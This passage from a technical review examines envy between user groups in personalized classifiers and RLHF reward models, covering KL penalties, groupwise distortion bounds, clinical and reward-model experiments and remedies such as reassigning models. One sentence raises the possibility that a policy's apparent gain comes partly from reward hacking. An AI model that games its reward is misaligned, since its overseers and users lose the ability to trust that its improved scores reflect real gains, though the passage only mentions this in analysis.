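| Expected reward for group A | 0.731 | 0.982 |
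| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.111 | 0.603 |
| Expected reward minus group A's penalty | 0.620 | 0.379 |

Group A envies group B when envy is measured by expected reward alone, with a gap of 0.251. Including A's penalty lowers the gap to −0.241, so A no longer envies B.

Giving both groups the same β doesn't necessarily solve the problem, as the earlier example of neutral and left-leaning answers showed. If β were 1 for both groups but group B valued response a at 4, the policies would be the same as in the table, because the formula depends only on r/β. In a Bradley–Terry model, values of 1 and 4 mean that members of group A choose response a over b in 73% of comparisons and members of group B in 98%. Group A could be less consistent because its members care less, disagree more or answer carelessly. In each case the same β leaves A's policy closer to the starting model. *Disentangling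 Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that in Rafailov and colleagues' method, a single coefficient combines the strength of the penalty with the amount of noise in people's choices.

A shared limit on the distance from the starting model rules out envy measured by expected reward, because it gives every group the same set of permitted policies. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) explains how this differs from a shared penalty. A policy trained with a penalty has the highest reward among policies no further from the starting model than it is. In the example, group A's policy is the best within a distance of 0.111, and group B's is the best within 0.603. If the developer instead limited both groups to 0.3, both policies would give response a about 87% of the time, however strongly each group felt.

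A developer who prefers a penalty could adjust β for each group until all the policies are equally far from the starting model on the prompts of the group whose envy is in question. The limit derived earlier on the measured envy gap is β times the difference between these distances, so the limit would then be zero. The extra work should be small because researchers already watch this distance closely during training, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

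Different starting models can create envy even when the groups have the same β and the same tastes. If group A's starting model gave response a 10% of the time and group B's gave it 50% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise these rates to 23% and 73%.

All these results assume that the developer can set the response probabilities for each prompt separately and that training finds the best policy. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and its training only approximates the best policy. No published experiment appears to have measured how much envy remains between groups as a result.

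### Whether the penalty matters to users

Group B's policy would give members of group A the response they prefer 98% of the time, compared with 73% for their own policy. If the rewards describe what they want, they are better off with group B's policy, and the penalty in A's training doesn't change that. Research on fine-tuning often judges policies this way, by their reward without the penalty. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) aims to match the best penalized policy, but observes that in many practical settings only the result without the penalty matters. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) trains every user's policy with the same starting model and the same strength of penalty, but evaluates the result by the true reward of the response with the highest estimated reward. By that standard, both groups in the example would always get response a, and there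 would be no envy.

The penalty does protect users, according to Rafailov and colleagues, by keeping the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and by preserving variety in the responses. Since group B's policy has moved further from the starting model, group A's apparent gain of 0.251 might come partly from reward hacking. Someone asking for story ideas might also prefer a policy that doesn't give the same response 98% of the time.

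But subtracting the penalty is a poor way to measure either harm. The penalty is as large for a harmless change in wording as for a harmful one, and the developer sets its size. The penalized measure also can't detect envy when training has succeeded.

Asking members of group A to choose between the two policies' responses would be more informative, because their choices can reflect flaws that the reward model misses. If the rewards in the example are accurate and members split evenly between identical responses, they would choose the response from group B's policy about 56% of the time. To find out whether they value variety, the developer could show them several responses from each policy at once.

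### When comparisons don't reveal a group's best policy

The common-set argument assumes that the developer can identify the best policy for each group. If members of a group disagree, that may be impossible even with unlimited data. Gölz and colleagues study how much average utility is lost because people report only which response they prefer, not by how much. They measure this loss by the distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best permitted policy's average utility to that of the policy the method learns.

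Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend this to groups. They consider one prompt with m possible responses. Each person values each response between 0 and 1, belongs to one or more of K groups, and makes a single comparison. Every policy must stay within a KL divergence τ of the starting model. The benchmark for group g is

W\*(g) = the highest average utility that any single permitted policy could give the members of g,

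chosen with full knowledge of what they want.

Their main theorem is about people's choices. Take the share of comparisons that a rival policy would win against the learned policy among members of g, and subtract the share it would lose. With probability at least 1 − δ, this margin is at most ε for every permitted rival and every group at once, where

ε = 8√(RH/N) + 8RH/N.

Here N is the expected number of comparisons from group g. R is m − 1 if the algorithm uses its current policy to pick one of the responses in each comparison, or m(m − 1)/2 if it picks pairs at random. H is τ + ln(2K/δ) plus a term that grows very slowly with the total number of comparisons.

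The theorem compares each group only with its own benchmark, but it implies a bound on envy if the groups don't overlap. All members of group h then receive the same policy. That policy is within the shared limit, so it is one of the rival policies the theorem covers. Members of group g would therefore choose its responses over those of their own policy at most (1 + ε)/2 of the time. As the number of comparisons grows, ε falls towards zero, and so does any envy measured by choice rate.

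The guarantee needs a lot of data, even for a single prompt. With six equal groups, four responses, τ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and the more efficient way of choosing pairs, 10,000 comparisons per group guarantee only that the choice rate is at most 73%. A million comparisons per group lower this bound to 52%.

For average utility, the implied bound is looser. Brodkey and colleagues assume that people choose according to a Bradley–Terry model, in which b measures how reliably they pick the response they value more. Someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one with probability σ(b). The learned policy then gives group g an average utility of at least W\*(g)/c − 2ε/b, where

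c = (b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)).

Another group's policy can't give g more than W\*(g), so

E(g, h) ≤ (c − 1) · V(g, g) + 2cε/b.

With unlimited data the last term vanishes, and another group's policy can serve g at most c times as well as its own. If b = 1, people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 73% of comparisons, and c is 1.08, so the other policy can be at most 8% better. If b = 4, they pick it in 98% of comparisons, and c is 2.07, so the other policy could be more than twice as good. The bound gets looser as people choose more reliably, because weak and strong preferences then produce nearly the same choices.

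Envy of nearly this size can occur. An example based on Brodkey and colleagues' proof has ten possible responses and b = 4. In group g, 17% of people value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. The other 83% value the special response at 0 and each of the rest at 0.1. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so the group's choices between any two responses split evenly. With one comparison per person, no algorithm can identify the special response or do better on average than picking a response at random. This gives group g an average utility of about 0.09. If everyone in group h prefers the special response and there is no limit on the policies, h's policy always gives that response, which has an average utility of 0.17 for group g. Group g therefore envies h by average utility, although its members would choose h's responses over their own only half the time.

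This depends on disagreement within the group. Brodkey and colleagues also prove a better guarantee for groups whose members mostly agree. Let D be the average utility that members of g would get if each received their own favourite response, minus W\*(g). For groups that don't overlap, the guarantee implies

E(g, h) ≤ (c − 1) · D + 2cε/b.

If all members of g have the same favourite response and the limit allows a policy that always gives it, D is zero and the envy disappears as the data grow. A tight limit can make D large even when all members have the same favourite.

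Brodkey and colleagues note that when groups don't overlap, developers can get guarantees of this kind without the new algorithm by running Nash learning from human feedback separately for each group. This method looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in head-to-head choices. Training an ordinary reward model for each group gives no comparable protection. It fits a single set of scores to people who disagree, and Gölz and colleagues prove that with a limit on the KL divergence, its distortion can grow exponentially with b. The resulting policies could be envy-free when measured by their own reward models' scores but leave large envy when measured by members' actual utility.

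Brodkey and colleagues tested their algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and expertise. They simulated one comparison per person in the training data and measured utility from held-out ratings. In the worst-served group, the best permitted policy would have been 8% better on average than the one the algorithm learned. Every policy that anyone received was also permitted, so giving any one of them to a whole group would have improved that group's average by no more than 8%. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, and the corresponding gap was 7%. Both tests used policies that choose among a few fixed responses rather than write their own text.

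Nash learning for the whole population did worse on the same data, with shortfalls of 28% for coffee and 36% for the answers about the sky. But it gave everyone the same policy, which rules out envy. Do and colleagues observed the same effect in simulated film and music recommendations. When their statistical model described each user's tastes with only one number, everyone received the same popular items and there was no envy.

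## How separately trained models come to create envy

If each group gets the model that serves it best out of a shared set, no group can envy another. Envy therefore means that something kept a group from getting its best available model. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A group may supply too little data, the type of model may be too simple to capture the differences between groups, training may minimise the wrong quantity, or the developer may choose the model with the best average performance.

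They illustrate these causes with small invented sets of cases that a classifier must label positive or negative. In most of the examples, one classifier serves every group and takes group membership as an input. A group's own model is then the classifier with that group entered as the input, and other groups can envy it as they could a separate model. The examples carry over fairly directly to reward models, because picking the better of two answers is also a yes-or-no prediction.

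### Too little data for a small group

One example has four groups of 250 people, with 125 cases from each group in the training data. In one group, 130 of the 250 people are positive, but only 60 of the 125 training cases are. The classifier's only input is a person's group, so each group's version predicts the label more common in that group's training data. This group's version labels everyone negative and gets 130 of the 250 wrong. In two of the other groups, most training cases are positive, so their versions label everyone positive. Either of those versions would get only 120 wrong in the first group, so the first group envies both by 4 percentage points.

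The envy doesn't show on the training data, where the group's own version makes 60 errors and the other two would make 65 each. A negative majority like this one would occur in about a third of random samples of 125 from this group, and in about 7% of samples of 1,250.

More data doesn't help if the data are unrepresentative. In another example, a group has 5 positive and 25 negative cases in the training data, but 30 positive and 25 negative once the classifier is in use. The group's version labels everyone negative and gets 30 of the 55 wrong, while a version that labels everyone positive would get 25 wrong. A group's reward model could fail in the same way if the people who supplied its comparisons were unlike most of the group's members.

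A rough formula shows which groups are most at risk:

E(g, h) ≈ e_g − e_h − d.

Here e_g and e_h are the accuracy that the two groups' models lose because their data are limited, and d is the accuracy that group g would lose because group h's model fits different tastes. Suppose a small group's model loses 8 points because of limited data, a large group's model loses 1 point for the same reason, and the small group would lose 4 points because of the difference in tastes. The small group then envies the large one by about 3 points. This kind of envy is usually a small group's envy of a larger one with similar tastes. In the cross-group table, the small group's score for its own model is high on the training data but low on held-out data.

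### Models that are too simple

Another of Suriyakumar and colleagues' examples divides 101 people by age and sex. The generic classifier labels everyone negative, because 51 of them are.

| | Positive cases | Negative cases | Errors from own version | Errors from generic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
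| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

The personalized classifier adds one amount to a person's score for being young and another for being female, and labels the person positive if the total is high enough. It gets young men and older women right only if each amount is enough by itself. Young women get both amounts, so the classifier wrongly labels all 24 of them positive. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but young women would be better off with the older men's version, which labels everyone negative, so their envy gap is 100 percentage points.

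This envy appears on the training data as well as on held-out data, and collecting more data wouldn't remove it. A developer could create the same problem in a language model by training one add-on for age and another for sex, then combining them for each user.

The classifier may also be unable to change how it uses the other information about people for each group. In a third example, the best rule for groups A and C is the same sloping line moved up or down, while the best rule for group B is a line with a different slope. A classifier that can only move the line serves A and C better than the generic classifier, but serves B worse.

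A model that is too simple can also serve a group badly without creating envy. *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) gives an example like the earlier one from Ustun and colleagues, in which a feature perfectly predicts opposite labels in the majority and the minority. A linear classifier has to give the feature the same weight in both groups, even if group membership is one of its inputs. If it is always right about the majority, the best it can do for the minority is to give everyone the same label, which is right half the time if the labels are evenly split. The majority's version would be wrong about every member of the minority, so the minority doesn't envy it. A separate classifier for the minority would have been right about all of them, but the cross-group table leaves it out because it includes only models that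 were trained.

Dwork and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size, the best shared classifier's error rate is, in the worst case, at least 25 percentage points higher than that of the best separate ones. They expect similar results for neural networks of limited size. Large language models can represent much more complicated differences between groups, so this cause probably matters less when a developer fine-tunes all of a model's parameters than when it trains only a small add-on.

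### A training loss that differs from what people care about

The earlier example of a reward model that scores answers by their number of paragraphs showed how training with the logistic loss can create envy when the developer measures accuracy. Suriyakumar and colleagues give a similar example with the hinge loss, which is larger the further a misclassified case lies from the dividing line. A mistake 10 units over the line adds 11 to the loss, as much as ten mistakes each 0.1 units over.

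In their example, group B has one extreme outlier. Training tilts group B's line to reduce the large penalty for that outlier. The tilted line misclassifies other members of the group, who would have done better with the generic classifier. Training that only counted errors would have misclassified the outlier and left the line where it was.

A developer can check for this cause by filling in the cross-group table twice with the training data, once using the training loss and once using the measure that matters to people. If envy appears only in the second table, the mismatch between the two measures caused it.

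### Choosing the model with the best average

Developers usually train several candidate models and keep the one that performs best overall. Suriyakumar and colleagues imagine a classifier that can use only one of two features, such as the results of two competing medical tests. They write that group B has 90 people, but the individual counts add up to 75.

| | Generic | Using test 1 | Using test 2 |
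|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in group A (60 people) | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Errors in group B (75 people) | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Total errors | 40 | 25 | 30 |

The developer picks test 1 because it gives the fewest errors overall. All of the improvement goes to group B, although test 2 would have halved group A's errors. Suriyakumar and colleagues present this as a violation for group A, but their counts don't show envy. Group B's version would make 40 errors on group A, twice as many as A's own. Group A is exactly as well off as with the generic classifier, so rationality holds too. Group A would have preferred test 2, but the cross-group table doesn't include candidates the developer discarded.

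Choosing by the average can still create envy if each candidate is a set of models. For example, a developer might have one reward model for a large group, with 80% of users, and another for a small group. The developer tries two training lengths and measures accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Large group, own model | 74 | 80 |
| Small group, own model | 70 | 62 |
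| Small group, large group's model | 66 | 67 |
| Average user, own group's model | 73.2 | 76.4 |

Longer training helps the large group's model, but the small group's model starts to memorise its few training examples. The developer trains for longer because this raises the average, which leaves the small group envying the large one by 5 points. With shorter training, the small group would have preferred its own model by 4 points.

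### Six clinical datasets

Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for these problems in six sets of medical records. The classifiers predicted sleep apnoea, heart disease or death in hospital, and the groups were combinations of age with either sex or HIV status. For each dataset, the researchers trained nine personalized models, combining three types of model (logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks) with three ways of including the group attributes. The simplest, one-hot encoding, makes a separate adjustment for each attribute, as in the example with young women. Intersectional encoding makes an adjustment for each combination of attributes. Decoupling trains a separate model for each combination.

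On held-out patients, the researchers measured the models' error rate, how accurately they ranked patients by risk, and how reliable their predicted risks were. According to the paper's text, the most common design in medicine, logistic regression with one-hot encoding, significantly harmed at least one group on four of the six datasets by error rate and on five by each of the other measures. The paper's results table, however, lists harmed groups on five datasets by error rate. Personalizing the model this way also slightly raised the overall error rate on four datasets.

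Decoupling had much larger effects in both directions. The table shows how many percentage points it cut from the error rate of logistic regression, compared with a generic model. Negative numbers mean more errors.

| Prediction | Patients | Overall | Best-off group | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock, first dataset | 1,341 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
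| Death after cardiogenic shock, second dataset | 5,289 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Heart disease | 181 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
| Death in intensive care, by age and sex | Over 21,000 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |
| Death in intensive care, by age and HIV status | 7,797 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |

These results are consistent with the trade-off between training on too little data and using a model that is too simple. Separate models can fit each group's own patterns, and on two of the larger datasets they did so with almost no harm to any group. The three smallest datasets each had a group whose error rate rose by about 8 points. The HIV dataset has many patients but presumably few who were HIV positive, and decoupling raised the error rate by 10 points for HIV-positive patients over 30. The heart disease figures are especially uncertain because the test set had only about 36 people across four groups.

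No method was best for every dataset and model type. For logistic regression, intersectional encoding worked best on the first cardiogenic shock dataset, and decoupling worked best for predicting death in intensive care by age and sex. For neural networks, the reverse was true. A method that helped one group could also harm another. On the first cardiogenic shock dataset, one-hot encoding harmed older men, and intersectional encoding helped them but harmed older women.

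The paper's counts of envious groups are less reliable than its evidence of harm. When performance is measured by ranking accuracy, the results table lists every group on every dataset as envious under one-hot and intersectional encoding. That can't be right for logistic regression. If all the members of a group reported a different group, their scores would all shift by the same amount and their ranking would stay the same, so no group could gain.

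### Envy in the kidney data

The clearest case of envy comes from a seventh dataset, of 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a logistic regression with one-hot encoding of sex and race to predict which of them would die. Men whose race was recorded as "other" would have had an error rate 5.6 percentage points lower if they had reported any other race.

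The likely cause is that the model was too simple, since it makes the same adjustment for race for men and women. Compared with a generic model, personalization lowered the error rate by 6.6 points for women of "other" race but raised it by 1.9 points for men in that group. Among Black patients, it lowered the rate by 3.5 points for women and raised it by 2.7 points for men. The paper describes the harm to both groups of men as statistically significant but reports no separate test for the 5.6 points. The test set had only about 410 patients, so if the six groups were equal in size, 5.6 points would be about four men.

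The model got 55.5% of Black women wrong, worse than a coin toss. A separate model for Black women would have done better by 33 points according to the results table, or 37 according to the text. A developer who checked only for envy could have missed this problem, because a one-hot model may serve a group badly whichever race its members report.

### Reward models that serve minorities badly

Research on reward models has found large differences in how well they serve majorities and minorities. *PAFO* measures these differences with two sets of simulated users. In the first, called Personal-LLM, ten existing reward models score eight answers to each prompt. Each of the 100 users weights the ten models' scores differently, usually putting nearly all the weight on one model. The user prefers the answer with the highest weighted score to the one with the lowest. The minority is the 15 users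 whose choices the others agree with least.

The second set, DSP, has five answers to each prompt, each in a different style. Of its 500 simulated users, 60% prefer an academic style and 25% a business style. The remaining 15% are the minority, split equally between entertainment, literary and ordinary styles. Each comparison pairs the user's favourite style with one of the other four, picked at random.

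Standard training produces one reward model from everyone's comparisons. On Personal-LLM, it picked the right answer 56.67% of the time for the minority and 87.88% for the majority. On DSP, the figures were 31.47% and 78.76%. The minority's 31% is worse than guessing because the reward model has learned the majority's preferences and applies them to everyone. A model that always ranked the academic style first and the business style second would be right about 93% of the time for the majority but only 25% for the minority.

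According to *PAFO*, common preferences dominate training because they supply more examples and more consistent ones. Giving the reward model information about each user doesn't necessarily help. Three methods that do this reached 50.33%, 34.00% and 70.33% for the minority on Personal-LLM, and the first two did worse than standard training.

These gaps measure disparity rather than envy, because they are differences in how well one reward model serves two groups. Measuring envy requires comparing how well two models serve the same group. In a cross-group table with a row for each group and a column for each model, that means comparing two columns in the same row, which is impossible with only one reward model.

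### Scoring each group with the other's reward model

A test for envy would need a reward model for each group, with both models scored on both groups' held-out comparisons. *PAFO* reports something close to this as a check on its method. It compares the minority's reward model with the shared model it started from, which the paper treats as the majority's.

| | Minority's reward model | Shared reward model |
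|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, minority users | 86.67 | 70.33 |
| Personal-LLM, majority users | 74.47 | 89.29 |
| DSP, minority users | 82.73 | 69.67 |
| DSP, majority users | 49.41 | 78.40 |

Neither group envies the other on either dataset. By switching models, the minority would lose 16 points on Personal-LLM and 13 on DSP, and the majority would lose 15 and 29. The table also supports *PAFO*'s explanation of the disparity, because a reward model that concentrates on the minority's preferences predicts them about as well as the shared model predicts the majority's. This suggests those preferences aren't unusually hard to learn.

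A reward model trained only on the majority's comparisons would probably suit the minority even less than the shared model does, so substituting the shared model probably didn't hide envy between these two groups. But envy is unlikely among these simulated users anyway, because their tastes are consistent and the groups differ sharply. By the rough formula above, envy is most likely when a small group's tastes are close to a larger group's. The DSP minority also combines three styles, so its average could hide envy within it. For example, users who like literary answers might be better served by a reward model for users who like entertaining ones.

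The clustering algorithm that Shashidhar and colleagues describe could provide the same kind of evidence from real people. It assigns each person to the cluster whose reward model makes that person's choices most probable, which requires scoring everyone's choices with every cluster's model. However, the experiment described earlier formed its clusters in another way and reported no such scores.

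### How reward models suffer when a group is small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, studied what happens to a group's reward model as the group shrinks. For reward models that add up weighted features of a response, they cite a bound on the error in the weights that is proportional to

√[(d + ln(1/δ)) / n_g],

leaving out a small extra term. Here n_g is the number of comparisons from group g, d is the number of features, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. A group that supplies 1% of the comparisons therefore has a bound ten times as large as it would if it had supplied them all.

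Mukherjee and colleagues trained reward models for two simulated groups and then trained one policy to maximise the reward of whichever group was worse off, as Chakraborty and colleagues had proposed. One task was to write film reviews, which the majority wanted to be short and the minority wanted to be positive and fairly short. The other was to solve maths problems, where the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. They compared separate reward models with reward models that share a layer trained on both groups' data. The table shows the policy's average score by the minority's true preferences.

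| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, separate | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Using the true preferences instead of learned reward models gave scores of 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for maths. For reviews, separate reward models served the minority worse the smaller it was. The trend was less regular for maths. The score was lower when the minority supplied 5% of the data than when it supplied 1%, so the amount of data can't be the only influence. The shared layer helped most when the minority was small, but did worse than separate reward models on maths when the minority supplied 15% or 20% of the data.

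Mukherjee and colleagues also derive a bound for the shared version that depends on the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's. This bound can't hold in general, because the layer represents a fixed number of traits, and if there are at least as many traits as groups, it can hold separate weights for each group. The best fit is then the same as with separate reward models. Both experiments had two groups, with 2 traits for reviews and 16 for maths, so the improvement must have come from something else, such as other parts of the network that both groups' data helped to train.

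Since one policy served both groups, these scores measure disparity and not envy. But they suggest looking for envy in small groups, because a group with 1% of the data might be better served by a larger group's reward model if the two want similar things.

### When the prompt mentions race or sex

A single language model can also treat groups differently if it responds to personal details in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward model encourages this. The researchers used 1,737 pairs of prompts that differed only in the person's race (Black or white) or sex (female or male). The best answer should have been the same for both prompts in a pair. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model, Skywork, scored each answer under both versions of the prompt. The researchers kept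 only answers that didn't mention race or sex.

The same answer scored 0.243 higher on average when the prompt described a white person instead of a Black person, and 0.236 higher when it described a man instead of a woman. The answer scored higher with the white person in 69% of comparisons and with the man in 74%.

Most of this difference has no effect on training, which only compares answers to the same prompt. But the difference was larger for answers written for white users, which gained 0.331 under the white version, than for answers written for Black users, which gained 0.153. Half the gap between these figures, about 0.09, is a bonus that answers get under the prompt they were written for. The bonus is about 0.15 when the prompts differ by sex instead of race. It rewards a language model for writing differently for each group even when both need the same answer.

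Demir and colleagues then trained a language model with this reward model and ran a comparison close to a test for envy. For each group's prompts, they scored the answers written for that group and those written for the other group, after swapping words such as "he" and "she". Before this training, the two sets of answers scored about the same. Afterwards, each group's own answers scored higher, so neither group envied the other by the reward model's scores.

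Those scores come from the reward model used to train the language model to treat the groups differently, so they are poor evidence of what people would prefer. Three other language models rated whether the answers treated people the same regardless of race or sex in four respects: substance, tone, the ability the answers assumed, and unrequested remarks about race or sex. The training lowered all four ratings.

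For example, one model, trained with an additional penalty for responding differently to paired prompts, was asked about the role of a male and of a female change management executive. Its answer about the man listed managing risk and improving performance among his main tasks, while its answer about the woman focused on gender inclusion. A woman who wanted to know what the job involves might well prefer the answer about the man, but no women chose between the answers in the experiment.

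## Removing envy that has been found

If group C envies group A because it would do better with group A's model, the developer can usually give group C a copy of that model. Training a new model costs more but may help group C more. Researchers have tested most of the methods below on classifiers, not language models. The exception is *PAFO*, which works with reward models, though only with simulated users.

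### Giving each group the best existing model

The simplest remedy is to give each group the model with the highest score in its row of the cross-group table, counting the generic model as a candidate. Each group then has its best model from the same set, which rules out both envy and irrationality, as shown earlier. This removes all measured envy in one step, because copying a model doesn't change any score in the table.

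In the first invented example, only group C needs a different model. Moving group C to group A's model raises the average across the three groups from 77% to 78.3%. The developer can then retire group C's old model and run two models instead of three.

The same remedy works for envy hidden inside broad groups. In the second invented example, the developer would give older women the men's model and younger men the women's model. Average accuracy would rise from 75% to 78% without any new training, but the developer would need to know each user's age as well as their sex.

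Reassignment requires a best model for each group. Measures such as accuracy and expected reward always provide one, but choice rates may not, because a group's majority preferences can form a cycle. Reassignment is also limited to the models that already exist, so a group that all of them serve badly will still be served badly.

### Why the winning score is too high

The highest of several scores, like the largest gap in a table, is usually an overestimate. Suppose four models each get 72% of a group's comparisons right in the long run, and the developer tests each of them on 500 comparisons. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the four scores averages about 74%, so the developer would expect a gain that doesn't exist. With models for 20 groups and a generic model, the highest of the 21 scores would average about 76%.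 Testing all the models on the same comparisons makes their errors more alike, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't eliminate it.

The developer should therefore choose the models on one set of comparisons and measure the gains on another. The second check is smaller. In the invented example, it takes six tests instead of nine because groups A and C now share a model.

A developer can reasonably reassign a model before the evidence of envy is statistically significant. Group C's 4-point gap on 500 comparisons did not pass the corrected threshold, which limits false claims of envy. But when the developer is choosing between two existing models, keeping the current one can also be a mistake. If there was no reason beforehand to favour either model, the data make it about 97% likely that group A's model is better for group C than group C's own model. The probability that group A's model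 is better for group C than the generic one is lower, at about 84% if those two models also disagree on a fifth of the comparisons.

When the scores are fairly accurate, a wrong choice can leave only a small envy gap. If every score in the table is within 2 points of its true value, each group's new model is within 4 points of the best available model for that group, so no group's envy gap can exceed 4 points.

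Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, tried this kind of selection on medical images and photographs of faces. They trained a specialist model for each group, then used separate validation data to choose between that specialist and the generic model. In one experiment, they used the models to detect signs of glaucoma in men and women. They made six choices over three runs, one for each sex in each run. In two of them, the chosen model did worse on the test data than the rejected one, by 0.1 and 0.4 points on a measure of ranking accuracy where guessing scores 50 and perfection 100.

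Selection still raised average ranking accuracy, from 80.5 to 81.2 for one sex and from 82.9 to 83.5 for the other. But always using the specialists would have given 81.3 and 83.5, so choosing between models was no better in this experiment. The experiment also tested only rationality, because neither sex could receive the other's specialist.

Tan and colleagues tried a second selection rule that also aimed to make the groups' results more equal. In one run, it gave one sex the generic model, which scored 82.0, instead of the specialist, which scored 83.1. This narrowed the difference between the sexes from 0.95 to 0.15 points. A developer who only wanted to remove envy would have had no reason to withhold the specialist.

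### Reassigning models to kidney patients

Suriyakumar and colleagues first propose giving the generic model to any group that envies another or does worse than it would with the generic model. Their personalized model for patients with acute kidney injury had raised the error rate for Black men and for men whose race was recorded as "other". Reassigning both groups to the generic model undid the harm.

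They write that this resolves every violation, but their figures suggest that some envy would remain. Reporting a different race would have lowered the error rate of men of "other" race by 5.6 points, while the generic model lowers it by only 1.9. White men would keep their version of the personalized model, so men of "other" race would still envy them by about 3.7 points. Using the white men's version for both groups would remove this envy. The generic model removes all of a group's envy only when no other group's model would serve that group better.

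The second proposal is to train a separate model on each group's patients, then give the group the best of that model, the generic model and its current version. A separate model lowers the error rate most for Black women, by at least 33 points, and lowers it by 15.6 points for Black men. The overall gain from personalization is 6.2 points. Men of "other" race gain only 1.3 points, so they would still prefer another race's version.

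These gains are probably overstated. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no separate data for choosing between models, so they appear to have used the same 410 or so patients both to choose the models and to measure the gains.

The paper also suggests not asking men for their race, which it says would reduce the overall error rate by 1 point. If all men then received the generic model, the error rate for white men would rise by 8.1 points. Based on the paper's figures, the average error rate for men could fall only if fewer than a quarter of them were white.

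### Adding preferences to the training problem

Zafar and colleagues train all the groups' classifiers together, so that training itself can prevent envy. Ideally, they would maximise accuracy subject to preferred treatment, their version of envy-freeness. But that condition counts favourable decisions, and the count changes in sudden jumps as training adjusts a classifier, which makes this problem very hard to solve. They replace the count with a sum of scores:

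Σ max(0, s_g(x)) ≥ Σ max(0, s_h(x)) for all groups g and h,

where both sums are over the members x of group g, and s_h(x) is the score that group h's classifier gives to x. A positive score means a favourable decision. Standard software can then find a good solution quickly, though not necessarily the best one.

A group can meet the condition and still have envy, because the sum of positive scores can differ from the number of favourable decisions. Suppose a group has ten members. Its own classifier gives one member a score of 6 and the rest negative scores, while another group's classifier gives five members a score of 1 and the rest negative scores. The positive scores sum to 6 and 5, so the condition holds, but the group gets one favourable decision from its own classifier and would get five from the other.

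On their artificial data, one group got favourable decisions 16% of the time from its own separately trained classifier and would have got them 20% of the time from the other group's. The constraints raised the first rate to 20% and lowered the second to 17%, while accuracy stayed at 87%. Both changes helped remove the envy, but only the first gave the group more favourable decisions.

Zafar and colleagues also used three real datasets, on whether defendants would reoffend, whether people had high incomes, and whether people stopped by the New York police were carrying illegal weapons. On each dataset, separately trained classifiers left at least one of the two groups envious. The constraints removed this envy with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding the preferred impact requirement, that each group do at least as well as under parity, reduced accuracy more. On the income data, the classifiers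 that met both requirements were slightly less accurate than the parity classifier. Zafar and colleagues think this may be partly because each group's classifier is trained only on that group's data.

The method needs group labels both during training and when the models are used, and the developer has to run a separate model for each group. It doesn't guarantee envy-freeness, because of the difference between the sum and the count. It also works only for certain types of classifier, which don't include neural networks.

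A developer could adapt the idea to reward models by adding a penalty whenever another group's model has a lower loss on group C's comparisons than group C's own model does. Training could then reduce the penalty by making the other model worse for group C. To prevent this, the developer could hold the other model fixed when calculating the penalty. The penalty would then only give group C's comparisons more weight. This makes little difference if group C's model is entirely separate, but it could help if the groups share part of a model.

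### Splitting groups step by step

Ustun and colleagues let the data determine how many models to train. Their algorithm starts with one model for everyone and splits the users by one attribute at a time:

1. Train a generic model for all users.
2. For each current group, try every attribute that hasn't yet divided it, and train a model for each resulting subgroup. Skip any split that leaves a subgroup with too little data.
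3. Estimate how likely each possible split is to cause envy or irrationality, and make the safest one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no splits remain, saving the set of models after each one.
5. Check every saved set on held-out data with McNemar tests, and discard any set with a significant violation.
6. Choose from the remaining sets, for example by taking the one with the lowest error rate for its worst-served group.

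In the example of older women and younger men, the algorithm might first split users by sex. The tests in step 5 compare the models for the narrowest groups the attributes allow, so with enough data they would reject the split by sex alone. The algorithm would still have saved sets of models that also split women or men by age. If all of those failed the tests too, the developer could use the generic model for everyone.

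The estimate in step 3 adds up

4 · exp(−n_g · t² / 2)

over all comparisons of a group's own model with the generic model or another group's model. Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g, and t is the lead of the group's own model on those examples. With 1,000 examples, a lead of 10 points adds 0.03 to the total and a lead of 5 points adds 1.15. The total is an upper limit on a probability but can be far above 1, so it is useful mainly for ranking splits.

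The formula also squares the lead, so being 10 points behind adds as much to the total as being 10 points ahead. This matters when several narrow groups share a model, because one of them may already envy another group on the training data. A developer who uses the formula should count that envy as a violation instead of squaring it.

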